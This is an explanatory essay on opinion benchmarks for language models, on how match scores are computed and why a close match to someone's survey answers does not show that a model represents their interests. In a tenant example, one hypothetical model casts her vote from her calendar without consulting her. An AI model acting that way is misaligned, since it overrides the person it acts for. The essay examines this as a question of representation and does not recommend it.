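# Does matching someone's survey answers mean a model represents their interests?

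## What is the difference between sharing someone's opinions and serving their interests?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write documents and carry out tasks. To find out whether a model suits a particular person or group, researchers often give it an opinion survey and measure how closely its answers match the ones those people gave. This kind of test is called an opinion benchmark, and its result is a match score. Many researchers take a high score as a sign that the model is aligned with those people. Whether the model would also look after them, or speak for them as they would wish on reflection, is a separate question. Political theorists debated a version of it long before computers existed, when they asked whether a member of parliament owes voters agreement or good judgement.

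### Asking a model a survey question

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) took multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and gave them to models with the answers lettered. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, so the researchers took the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaled them to add up to one. If a model assigns 0.6 to "A great deal" and 0.1 to "Not at all", the researchers can compare those figures with the shares of respondents who chose each answer.

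A model given only the question shows its default stance. Researchers can also give it a persona, a description of someone to answer as ("pretend you are a Democrat"), and see whether its answers move towards that group's. Neither procedure depends on the model believing anything. Santurkar and colleagues write that they regard language models as reflecting the opinions of the people who helped make them, not as having opinions of their own.

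*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of AI alignment as making a system work with human intentions and values. A tester can look up the right answer to an arithmetic problem, but people disagree about the death penalty, and there is no answer key. Surveys offer a substitute for judging whether a model's answers align with people's values. They record what people said in response to questions that specialists worded carefully, together with each respondent's age, party or religion.

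Sorensen and colleagues turn this substitute into a definition. They call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group "which we want the model to represent" if it is as likely to give each answer as the group is. If 30 per cent of a city's residents say they oppose a rule, such a model gives that answer 30 per cent of the time. The theorist Thomas Fossen, whose distinction appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, separates the way a picture represents its subject from the way an elected politician represents voters by acting for them. A model that reproduces a group's answers represents the group as a picture does, but the definition doesn't require it to act for the group.

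The difference mattered little in practice while models only filled in questionnaires, but researchers now build models that act. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents, for instance over how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. To learn what gives an agent influence, they ran 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people. They scored how close the group's final budget came to the one each simulated person had stated beforehand, from 0 for no funding in common to 100 for an identical split. When 746 real people went through the process, they changed their policy views significantly, and they changed them more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. An agent that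 scores well may therefore be arguing for a budget that the person would no longer support after taking part in the discussion.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) find in *From Delegates to Trustees* that, in much of the emerging work on AI representatives, researchers treat people's expressed preferences, such as survey answers, as the ground truth and score a model by how accurately it reproduces them.

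Models still do badly on that test in some settings. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports for the Pew Research Center that surveys of "digital twins", simulated stand-ins for human respondents, estimate the public mood poorly and are especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Better models may close the gap, but even a perfect match would leave open the question of what a match means, so it is simplest to start with a case where the match is perfect.

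### The tenant and the lease rule

Suppose a tenant says in a housing survey that the city should allow only twelve-month leases. She fears eviction, and the rule would prevent a landlord from putting her on a monthly contract and ending it at short notice. But she also has job plans that will require her to move to another city in six months. She has not realized that, under the rule, her next lease would bind her for six months after she moves.

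"What she wants" could now refer to any of four things.

Her *stated opinion* is "yes", the answer she gave at that moment to the question as asked. It is the only one of the four that the survey records.

Her *considered opinion* is the view she actually reports after she has had balanced information, heard some argument and had time to think. Suppose a friend points out the conflict between the rule and the move, and she thinks about it for a week. She may now say no, or she may still say yes because the survey asked about a rule for the whole city and she thinks other tenants need the protection more than she needs a short lease. Either answer would be her considered opinion, which she doesn't have until somebody shows her the conflict.

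Her *reflective preference* is what she would want, or would endorse wanting, after adequate reflection, whether or not she ever does that reflection. A week with one new fact may not be enough. Given longer, she might realise that she took up the job plan mainly to please her family, that she would rather stay, and that she wants a secure year in the same flat after all. No form can record this preference, so somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate can be wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discusses a similar idea called informed preferences, where an AI system does what a person would want it to do if she were rational and informed. Gabriel also notes a drawback, which is that aiming at such preferences requires applying a corrective filter to the ones people actually show, so the method no longer rests on observation alone.

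Her *interest* is what would make her life go better or advance her aims, whether or not she now says so. Here, that seems to include being able to leave in six months without paying rent on an empty flat, and keeping her home until then. Theories differ about what else counts as an interest and who may decide. Even well-informed wishes can conflict with a person's interests. Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, notes that someone with full information and sound reasoning about means could still pursue any end, including one that harms her. Hardship can also lead people to ask for less. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's remark that someone with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile herself to deprivation more easily than others do. For example, a tenant who has been evicted twice might ask for a year's protection from eviction and not think to ask for more.

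A stated opinion is less substantial than the targets Gabriel considers for AI alignment: instructions, intentions, preferences shown in behaviour, informed preferences, interests and moral values. The tenant's yes is not quite any of these. She gave no instructions, and she has not yet shown a preference by signing or refusing a lease.

Now suppose the city holds an online vote on the rule and lets residents have a language model vote for them. Three models could cast her vote.

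One model has her past survey answers, predicts that she would say yes, and votes yes. Another finds a job plan in her calendar and messages and votes no without consulting her. A third finds the same plan but, before voting, tells her that the rule would tie her to a flat she means to leave and asks what she wants to do. In political theory terms, the first model acts as a delegate, who does what people say they want, and the second acts as a trustee, who does what he or she judges best for them.

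An opinion benchmark would score the model that predicts her yes as correct and the model that acts on the job plan as wrong. The model that responds with a question gives no answer to score. All three carry risks for her. The predicted yes may leave her paying for an empty flat. She may have quietly dropped the job plan, or she may care more about her neighbours' security than about her own lease. Even the question takes up her time, and its wording could influence her reply.

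### What a case of representation contains

To decide which of these models, if any, represents the tenant, we need an account of what representation involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven parts that almost any account of political representation will include. The table compares them with the tenant's case and with a perfect match to her survey answers.

| Part | In the tenant's case | What a perfect match settles |
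|---|---|---|
| Who represents | The model that handles her vote | Which model produced the answers |
| Whom it represents | The tenant | Whose answers served as the reference |
| What it represents | Her stated opinion, considered opinion, reflective preference or interest | Her stated opinion only |
| What the representative mainly does | Votes, advises or asks | That it can answer survey questions |
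| The setting | A binding vote on a city rule | Nothing beyond the survey |
| The audience | The city that counts the vote | Nothing |
| What the representation leaves out | The job plan, and the fear behind her yes | Nothing |

The entry about whom the model represents is less certain than it looks, because most opinion benchmarks compare a model with groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80 per cent of people favour an option, and in the other 20 per cent do. A model reverses the two figures. Its overall split is still 50–50, the same as the population's, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. If the groups were tenants and landlords, the model would match the city perfectly while answering for tenants as landlords would. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that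 accurately predicting one user's preferences does not show that a model represents the disagreements in a population.

The omissions matter most for the tenant. Nobody asked her about her plans, so even an exact match with her answers can't show whether a model has overlooked them. The match also doesn't capture her reason for answering yes. A model might reach the same answer from the premise that short leases lower property values, and its score would be the same. Nor does a match show that she gave anyone permission to represent her, since all she did was fill in a survey.

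Researchers have a good reason to measure stated opinions, which are easier to measure than interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the literature on political representation still has no agreed understanding of interests that researchers could turn into a measurement, and this difficulty led political scientists to study what constituents say they prefer instead. Opinion benchmarks use the same approach, which is sensible for describing public opinion but risky when a reader takes the description as proof that a model can be trusted to act.

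### Two claims to test

The first claim is that a close enough match between a model's answers and a person's survey answers is *sufficient* for the model to represent that person's interests. One clear case of a model that matches someone's answers but doesn't serve their interests would refute this claim, and the model that predicts the tenant's yes is the obvious candidate.

The other claim is that a match is *necessary*, meaning that a model represents a person's interests only if its answers agree with that person's survey answers. A counterexample would be a model that serves someone's interests while departing from their survey answers. The model that acts on the job plan might be one, and so might the model that asks, if the tenant changes her mind and it then votes no. Whether either is a real counterexample depends on what a representative owes people and what an interest is. Both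 claims can also be restated in terms of considered opinions or reflective preferences instead of interests, and some of these claims could be true while others are false.

Few researchers say outright that matching someone's answers is sufficient for representing their interests. Santurkar and colleagues say their measure captures one aspect of alignment and warn that closer agreement with some groups may be undesirable (they mention racist views). They offer their questions as a probe for developers and users, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". But researchers implicitly assume sufficiency when a match score is their only evidence that a model can stand in for somebody. Even if both claims are false, a match could still be useful evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends a similar position about preferences in general. It argues that people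 construct preferences out of their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about those things and can serve as proxies for values, but they are not what an AI system should aim at.

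## How do opinion benchmarks score a match?

Researchers score a match by measuring the gap between a poll's results and a model's answer probabilities, using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. Santurkar and colleagues supplied the poll, the probabilities and the rule for measuring the gap in a dataset called OpinionQA, which other researchers still use.

### From a poll to two distributions

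The 1,498 questions in OpinionQA come from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew's respondents belong to a standing panel of about 10,000 people in the United States, recruited by mail from randomly chosen addresses. They report traits such as age, income, religion and party. Santurkar and colleagues used twelve of these traits to form 60 groups, including Mormons, widowed people and households earning less than $30,000 a year. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that chose each answer, giving more weight to kinds of people who were underrepresented in the sample.

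To get the same kind of shares from a model, researchers convert the logarithms of the probabilities it gives each answer. One Pew question asks how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, with four answers from "A great deal" to "Not at all". In one example, Santurkar and colleagues told OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 to answer as a Democrat, and it returned log probabilities of −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Undoing the logarithms gives about 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers close to zero. Dividing each by their sum gives 55 per cent for "A great deal" and 45 per cent for "A fair amount". Pew also lets people refuse to answer, but the researchers compare refusals separately because they have no natural place on a scale.

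The division discards any probability the model gave to something other than an answer letter. In 2023, some models put only about 30 per cent of their probability on the listed answers. This is less of a problem with newer models. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that every model it tested put at least 96.7 per cent of its probability on the options of a five-step scale.

There are now two distributions to compare, and the order of the answers matters. If every respondent says "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" is nearer the mark than one that always answers "Not at all", yet several common measures of distance treat the two models as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore number the answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other. Shifting all the answers by one step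 costs 1, and shifting half of them by two steps also costs 1. The score is then

score = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

where W is the Wasserstein distance for a question and N is its number of answers. Since N − 1 is the largest distance possible, the score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means identical distributions on every question.

### One question by hand

Suppose a poll asks tenants whether the city should allow only twelve-month leases. The figures below are invented, and the running totals add up the shares from the top.

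| Answer | Tenants | Model | Tenants, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Support | 30% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Oppose | 15% | 30% | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Strongly oppose | 5% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

When the answers have an order, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between the two sets of running totals, which here is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.55. With four answers, the largest possible distance is 3, so the score is 1 − 0.55/3, or about 0.82.

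A model that used no information about tenants and spread its answers evenly over the four options would score 0.75 on this question. A model that always answered "Strongly support" would also score 0.75, although only half of the tenants gave that answer. A model that reversed the tenants' answers, so that half of them appeared strongly opposed, would still score 0.50. A score therefore means little until it is compared with what a model with no information about the group would score on the same questions.

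The formula also treats each question separately, so it ignores which answers come from the same person. For example, a survey might ask each tenant in two groups of four about both the lease rule and a cap on rent increases.

| | Group A: lease rule | Group A: rent cap | Group B: lease rule | Group B: rent cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tenant 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
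| Tenant 3 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tenant 4 | No | No | No | Yes |

Both groups split 50–50 on both questions, so any model gets the same score against Group A as against Group B. But half of Group A wants both protections and half wants neither, while everyone in Group B wants exactly one. If the city adopted both protections, two people in Group A would get everything they wanted and two would get two protections they oppose, while everyone in Group B would get one they support and one they oppose. Someone negotiating for these tenants would need to know which group they were representing.

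### What the models of 2023 scored

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All nine are several generations old, so their scores don't describe current models.

*Representativeness* measures how closely a model's default answers match those of all respondents or of one group. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall population than any of the models was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

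After training a model on internet text, developers often train it again using people's judgements of its answers, partly to make it fit human wishes better. In OpenAI's models, this second round coincided with lower scores and a change in whom the models most resembled. The model davinci, which had only the first round, scored 0.801 against people in households earning under $30,000 and 0.777 against those earning $100,000 or more. For text-davinci-003, which had both rounds, the scores were 0.692 and 0.708. This later model typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer, and its answers tended towards what most liberals and moderates said. For example, it approved of President Joe Biden with more than 99 per cent probability, whereas Democrats mostly approved of him but were less unanimous.

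The model ada scored best for nearly every group, though it has about one five-hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest model tested. When the researchers told models to answer as a particular group, the other models' answers generally moved closer to that group's, but ada's did not. Its high scores may come more from spreading its answers across the options, which earned 0.75 in the tenants' example, than from any information about what Americans think.

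*Steerability* measures this response to instructions. The researchers chose 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, described each group to the model in three ways, and kept the description that gave the best match on each question. This favors the model, because the description is chosen after seeing which one worked. Even so, the gains were modest. In most cases every group's score rose by a similar amount, so the groups a model had matched badly were still behind.

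*Consistency* is the share of topics on which the group a model matches best is also the group it matches best overall. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. text-davinci-003, for instance, leaned liberal overall but came closest to conservatives on religion. As Santurkar and colleagues point out, people can hold mixed views too, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault.

### Resembling a group, imitating a group and predicting a person

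Researchers use "matching" to mean at least three different things: a model's default stance resembles some group's answers, the model predicts a group's answers when told to, or it predicts the answers of one named person. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. The model that voted yes for the tenant in the housing example needed to do the third.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared resemblance and imitation across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs around the world. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two and ignores the order of the answers. On the invented lease figures,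 this formula gives 0.72 (with logarithms to base 2) and OpinionQA's gives 0.82, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

When asked the questions without further instruction, the tested model, from the AI company Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. But when asked how someone from a given country would respond, the model gave answers most similar to those of respondents in that country.

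This improvement in the average hid some crude answers. One question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 per cent of Russians call it unacceptable and 42 per cent call it acceptable. By default the model chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked it to answer as a Russian, that figure rose to 73.9 per cent, and "morally acceptable" fell to 0.5 per cent. The model moved in the right direction but far overshot real Russian opinion, and its written explanation appealed to Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values. The benchmark has a similar weakness because, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge, it averages everyone in a country together. Studies of this kind also mainly cover groups in the United States or a handful of countries, as Liu, Kaneko and Chu note in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with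 Global Human Opinion*.

Predicting one person's answers takes much more information. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also completed other tests and the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire. A language model then tried to predict each participant's answers from what that participant had said, without seeing the answers it was predicting. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again.

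The repeat matters because people don't always give the same answer twice, and it would be odd to fault a model for missing an answer that the person herself would not repeat. The study's first version therefore divided the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80 of her 100 answers and the model gets 68 of the original 100 right, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reported the same figure for the study, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reminds readers that it isn't a rate of raw agreement.

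Park and colleagues revised the study in November 2026, using the model Claude Opus 5.5, and now report the two accuracies side by side. The last column below shows the ratio calculated from their new figures.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers right | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% | 76% |
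| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores a normalised 75 per cent, even though it treats all 1,052 people as identical. Using a description of each person's age, race, gender and politics improves on that baseline by about one percentage point of raw accuracy. Using their interview improves on it by ten, which reflects real information about the individual. Simulations built from demographics agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person (75 per cent) than with the person they were meant to imitate (61 per cent). Simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73 per cent) than with the generic simulation (64 per cent).

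Park and colleagues also checked how strongly answers to different questions correlate, which the OpinionQA score doesn't measure. Among the participants, the average strength of the correlation between two answers was 0.12, on a scale where 1 means that one answer's rank determines the other's. In simulations from demographics it was 0.36, and using interviews and surveys lowered it to 0.21. The simulated people's answers were more strongly correlated than the real participants' answers, which made them more like the two camps of Group A than a real population.

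Participants played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player, and the results bear directly on whether a model that can predict someone's answers could act for her. Richer information about a person did not improve the predictions. Simulations that used interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for those that used demographics and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. Five games are a small sample, but they don't support the idea that a model good at predicting survey answers will also predict what people do when money is at stake.

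### Should a model copy the spread of opinion?

Distributional pluralism, the proposal by Sorensen and colleagues that a model should give each answer as often as a population does, turns the match score from a description into a goal. Wu and Bodhwani write it as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of group g that gives it. A perfect OpinionQA score against a group would mean that the two sides are equal on every question in the dataset. The human side is itself an estimate from a sample, and it gets shakier as the groups get smaller.

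Sorensen and colleagues describe two other ways for a model to handle disagreement. Overton pluralism means laying out the range of reasonable views, and steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a perspective that someone specifies. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with a plan to expand car-free streets. An Overton answer would set out the case for a broad expansion, one with exemptions, and no change. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first would work out what follows from that priority. A distributional model would choose each option as often as residents do.

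Copying the spread of opinion makes sense when someone wants to know that spread. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of a Californian who wonders how the state will vote on a ballot measure. Copying makes less sense when one person asks for help. If 80 per cent of tenants support the lease rule, a distributionally pluralistic model that had to recommend a vote would tell the tenant to support it in 80 conversations out of 100 and to oppose it in the other 20. The advice she got would depend on chance rather than on her job plan.

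### What models encode and what they output

All of the scores so far depend on a model's outputs. Researchers can also train a small statistical model to predict a group's survey answers from the numbers a language model computes on the way to its output. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang did this for 22 demographic groups in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026). The predictions matched the distributions of human answers 52 to 66 per cent better than the language model's own answers did. The method was competitive with retraining the language model on survey data and used nearly 300 times less computation.

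They traced the difference to the last step, in which the model converts its internal numbers into probabilities for the next word. Information about groups appears in the middle of the computation, but much of it does not reach the answer. They also found internal features that respond to particular groups. Altering these features moved the model's answers towards or away from those groups, so the features help determine what the model outputs.

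Other work from 2026 found similar but less uniform results. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to six national elections and seven models, and found that internal readings predicted votes better than the models' outputs did in some cases but not all. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that how closely the readings matched real surveys depended heavily on where in the model they were taken. For groups defined by religion and party together, the correlation with survey results was 0.26 at the best point in the model's main stream of computation and 0.60 in the best of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Picking the best of many heads inflates the second figure, but after a correction the heads still did better for five of the six kinds of group.

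A model can have information about a group and still get a low match score. But reading that information accurately from the model's internals doesn't help a user who sees only the output, and the researchers needed real survey answers to learn how to read it.

Survey answers can also improve the outputs. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that one to ten real examples are enough to calibrate a model's distributions, though success varies by group. Jo trained a small open model on 70 per cent of the OpinionQA questions and tested it on questions it had not seen. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Some of that gain needed no new information about any particular question, since adjusting the original model's confidence by one fixed amount for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17.

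How much a model can improve on the national figure depends on how much groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), from November, measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to make two distributions equal. On new questions from survey families its model had already seen, the error was 4.5 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for the national figure. The model got the direction of group differences right 84.3 per cent of the time, so it had learned something about the groups, but most of its match to their answers came from what they share with the rest of the country.

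Developers can now train models to score better, which makes it more important to ask whether they should. Jo found that a model trained to reproduce the spread of answers on the television quiz *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively. Santurkar and colleagues, who offered OpinionQA as "a probe rather than a benchmark", had already warned that even an exact match with the whole population may be undesirable. They also feared that a model that adapts smoothly to every group could deepen polarisation by giving each its own echo chamber.

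## What does a high match score leave unproved about the model?

A match score describes the answers a model gave to one set of questions, asked in one way. People who rely on it usually assume more, such as that the answers would stay the same if the questions were reworded, or that the model will treat a user in conversation as its survey answers suggest. Researchers have been testing such assumptions since 2023, and several do not hold. Better measurement fixes only some of these failures.

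### Would the model give the same answers again?

The US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey asks people about such things as their sex, whether they have health insurance and whether they have given birth in the past twelve months. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 of its questions to 43 models, using the probabilities of the answer letters as Santurkar and colleagues had done. These questions have no correct answer for a model, which has no sex or insurance, so the researchers tested whether each model's distribution of answers resembled that of the 3.2 million people in the census data.

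The answers turned out to depend heavily on the letters. The researchers showed each model the same question with the answers in different orders, and recorded how often it picked whichever answer came with the letter A. Their measure of the bias is

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

where k is the number of answers. Over all the orders, each answer sits next to the A equally often, so a model that responds only to content picks A exactly 1/k of the time and scores zero. All the models showed a substantial bias, and it was particularly strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. By reversing the two answers to the question about sex, a researcher could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, appear to represent a population with far too many women instead of far too many men.

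Averaging a model's answers over all orderings of the options cancels the bias. After averaging, models trained only to predict text spread their answers almost evenly over the options on every question, even the one about giving birth, to which most people answer no. Models with further training varied more from question to question. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, but they were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

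A model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to represent any group that is evenly divided. Suppose it splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question. By the OpinionQA formula, it scores 0.95 against a group that splits 55–45 and 0.60 against one that splits 90–10, though it has no information about either group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The groups that the simplest models in OpinionQA matched best, such as people on low incomes and moderates, gave more evenly spread answers than other groups in the same category. Widowed people and those over 65, whom the models matched badly, gave the least evenly spread answers in theirs. The models may have seemed close to poorer Americans only because both spread their answers evenly.

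Order effects are easy to correct once someone looks for them. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) describes the chance that a model picks a given answer as

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's underlying lean, m is the push from the order or wording, s sets how decisively the lean turns into a choice, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The push is added when the order or wording favours the answer and subtracted when it doesn't. Suppose a model answers yes 88 per cent of the time when "yes" comes first and 50 per cent when it comes last. Applying the inverse of σ to these figures gives 2 and 0. Their average, 1, is the lean with the push removed, which corresponds to 73 per cent. A researcher who had asked only once would have called the model either firmly in favour or undecided, depending on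 the order used.

Correcting for order effects doesn't remove the even spread, which became visible only once those effects were gone. All 43 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may not repeat the result. Similar problems have persisted, though. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), whose results now include models from 2026, leaves out four models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, because of excessive refusals, instability or sensitivity to the order of the answers.

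Surveys also force a choice that a model might not make otherwise. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. Of twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Röttger and colleagues gave the statements to ten models without such prompts. Four never picked an option and a fifth did so once. The model that answered most often, a version of Mistral 7B, still gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 63 argued both sides of the statement and 95 included a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion.

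To get models to pick an answer, Röttger and colleagues added to the prompt that the user would otherwise lose their job. This made some models comply, but others that had been answering stopped. Keeping that threat, they phrased the opening question in ten nearly identical ways. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across the ten phrasings, it gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. Answers changed again when models could write freely. Even within a survey format, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the option with the highest letter probability, the measure many benchmarks use, often isn't the one the model writes out.

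Questionnaires can still show a model's general political leaning, even when its individual answers are noisy. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test's political map under all ten phrasings. But a general leaning isn't enough for someone who wants a model to vote on the lease rule, because that one answer has to be right.

The models in these 2024 experiments are long obsolete. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev 2026) tests newer ones on issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. Each model places itself on a five-point scale between two opposed policies, so it can declare neutrality but can't support both. Large and small models alike rarely chose neutrality, which suggests that the widespread evasion of 2024 has receded, at least in this format. Their answers were often incoherent, but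 where they did take stances, those stances were remarkably similar across models. A close match between one model and some group may therefore reflect what current models have in common more than anything specific to that model.

Recent models can answer very consistently when a question is repeated word for word. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the closed-source models received each multiple-choice prompt five times, and in one of the test's conditions their answers never switched sides on an issue. But replacing neutral terms with ones that supporters or opponents of a policy prefer did shift models' answers, by similar amounts in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Repeating a question is therefore a weak test of stability. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared factual questions with questions about values and found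 that robustness depends on the type of question, the kind of change and the model, so a model that passes one such check may fail another.

Using a larger model doesn't reliably fix this either. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), Google's Gemma models gave consistent answers 48.4 per cent of the time with 1 billion parameters, 64.2 per cent with 4 billion and 49.9 per cent with 12 billion. All of these are small by current standards, and the paper suggests that the models tested, which were run locally, may have been too small to hold a consistent stance. It also cautions that someone has to interpret free-text replies before they can be compared with multiple-choice answers, and that some apparent changes of stance are disagreements about how to classify a reply.

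Khan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about surveys that compare models with national cultures. According to *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), Khan's team found that results varied with the format of the question, and that models responded erratically when told to answer from a particular culture's perspective. The team also found that agreement with a culture on one dimension didn't predict agreement on others, which would be a problem even if every answer were stable.

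### Do separate matches add up to an outlook?

A model can get a perfect match score of 1 and still pair the answers wrongly, because the score ignores which answers come from the same person. In the invented survey below, 100 people and a model's 100 simulated respondents say whether religion should play a larger role in society and whether mothers of young children should stay at home. Both groups split 50–50 on each question.

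| Answers | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 30 | 50 |
| Yes on religion only | 20 | 0 |
| Yes on mothers only | 20 | 0 |
| No to both | 30 | 50 |

The correlation between the two answers is 0.2 among the people and 1 among the simulated respondents. Forty of the people combine a yes with a no, but none of the simulated respondents do. If someone used the model to guess the second answer of a person who said yes to the first, they would be wrong 20 times out of 50.

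Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, looked for this error in real data. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey, all in a single conversation. Libovický ran the conversation many times and treated each run as one respondent. The correlations between every pair of questions form a table that can be compared with the same table for a country's people. The *self-correlation distance* summarizes the difference between the two tables as one number. The distance between two human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

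The best average match came from Mistral's model when it reasoned before answering. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference between its answers and the average American's was 0.022, within the range found between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, far larger than the distance between any two human populations in the study. Meta's LLaMA 3, in the same set-up, had a worse average match (0.059) but a smaller self-correlation distance (1.29). Models gave especially uniform patterns of answers on cultural identity and national pride, where people are more mixed.

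Part of this rigidity may come from the method. A model that can see its earlier answers may stay consistent with them, and repeated runs of one model only roughly approximate different people. The models were also small. Still, Park and colleagues found excess correlation even when a much stronger model imitated real individuals, although using two-hour interviews reduced it. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (November 2026) points the same way. It compared models with 1,991 Chilean adults, each of whom had made 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. The simulated preferences covered a narrower range than the real ones, and how they lined up with left and right depended on the prompt.

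Different measures of the average match can also favour different models. Libovický compared the mean squared difference, which uses only average answers, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses the whole distribution. If the two measured the same thing, their correlation across set-ups would be near 1. It was 0.465 overall, 0.832 for Mistral's model and only 0.276 for LLaMA 3. Libovický calls the correlation weak, which slightly overstates it, since the overall figure rises to 0.717 when only rank order counts. But a researcher who reports only one measure could easily reach a different conclusion from one who reports only the other.

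How researchers get answers from the model can matter more than their choice of measure. Many studies use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word and so gives one fixed reply, while sampling lets the reply vary from run to run. When Libovický changed only the decoding method for Mistral's model, from sampling to greedy, its difference from Americans rose from 0.022 to 0.188. The largest difference between any two countries in the study was 0.069, between Germany and Iran. The decoding method alone could therefore make the same model look as close to Americans as a Western neighbour, or further from them than any country in the comparison.

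### From the questionnaire to the conversation

Pollsters assume that people's answers have some relation to their behavior. Libovický notes that nothing guarantees this for a language model, which might give questionnaire answers that favor one value and then write text that reflects a different one.

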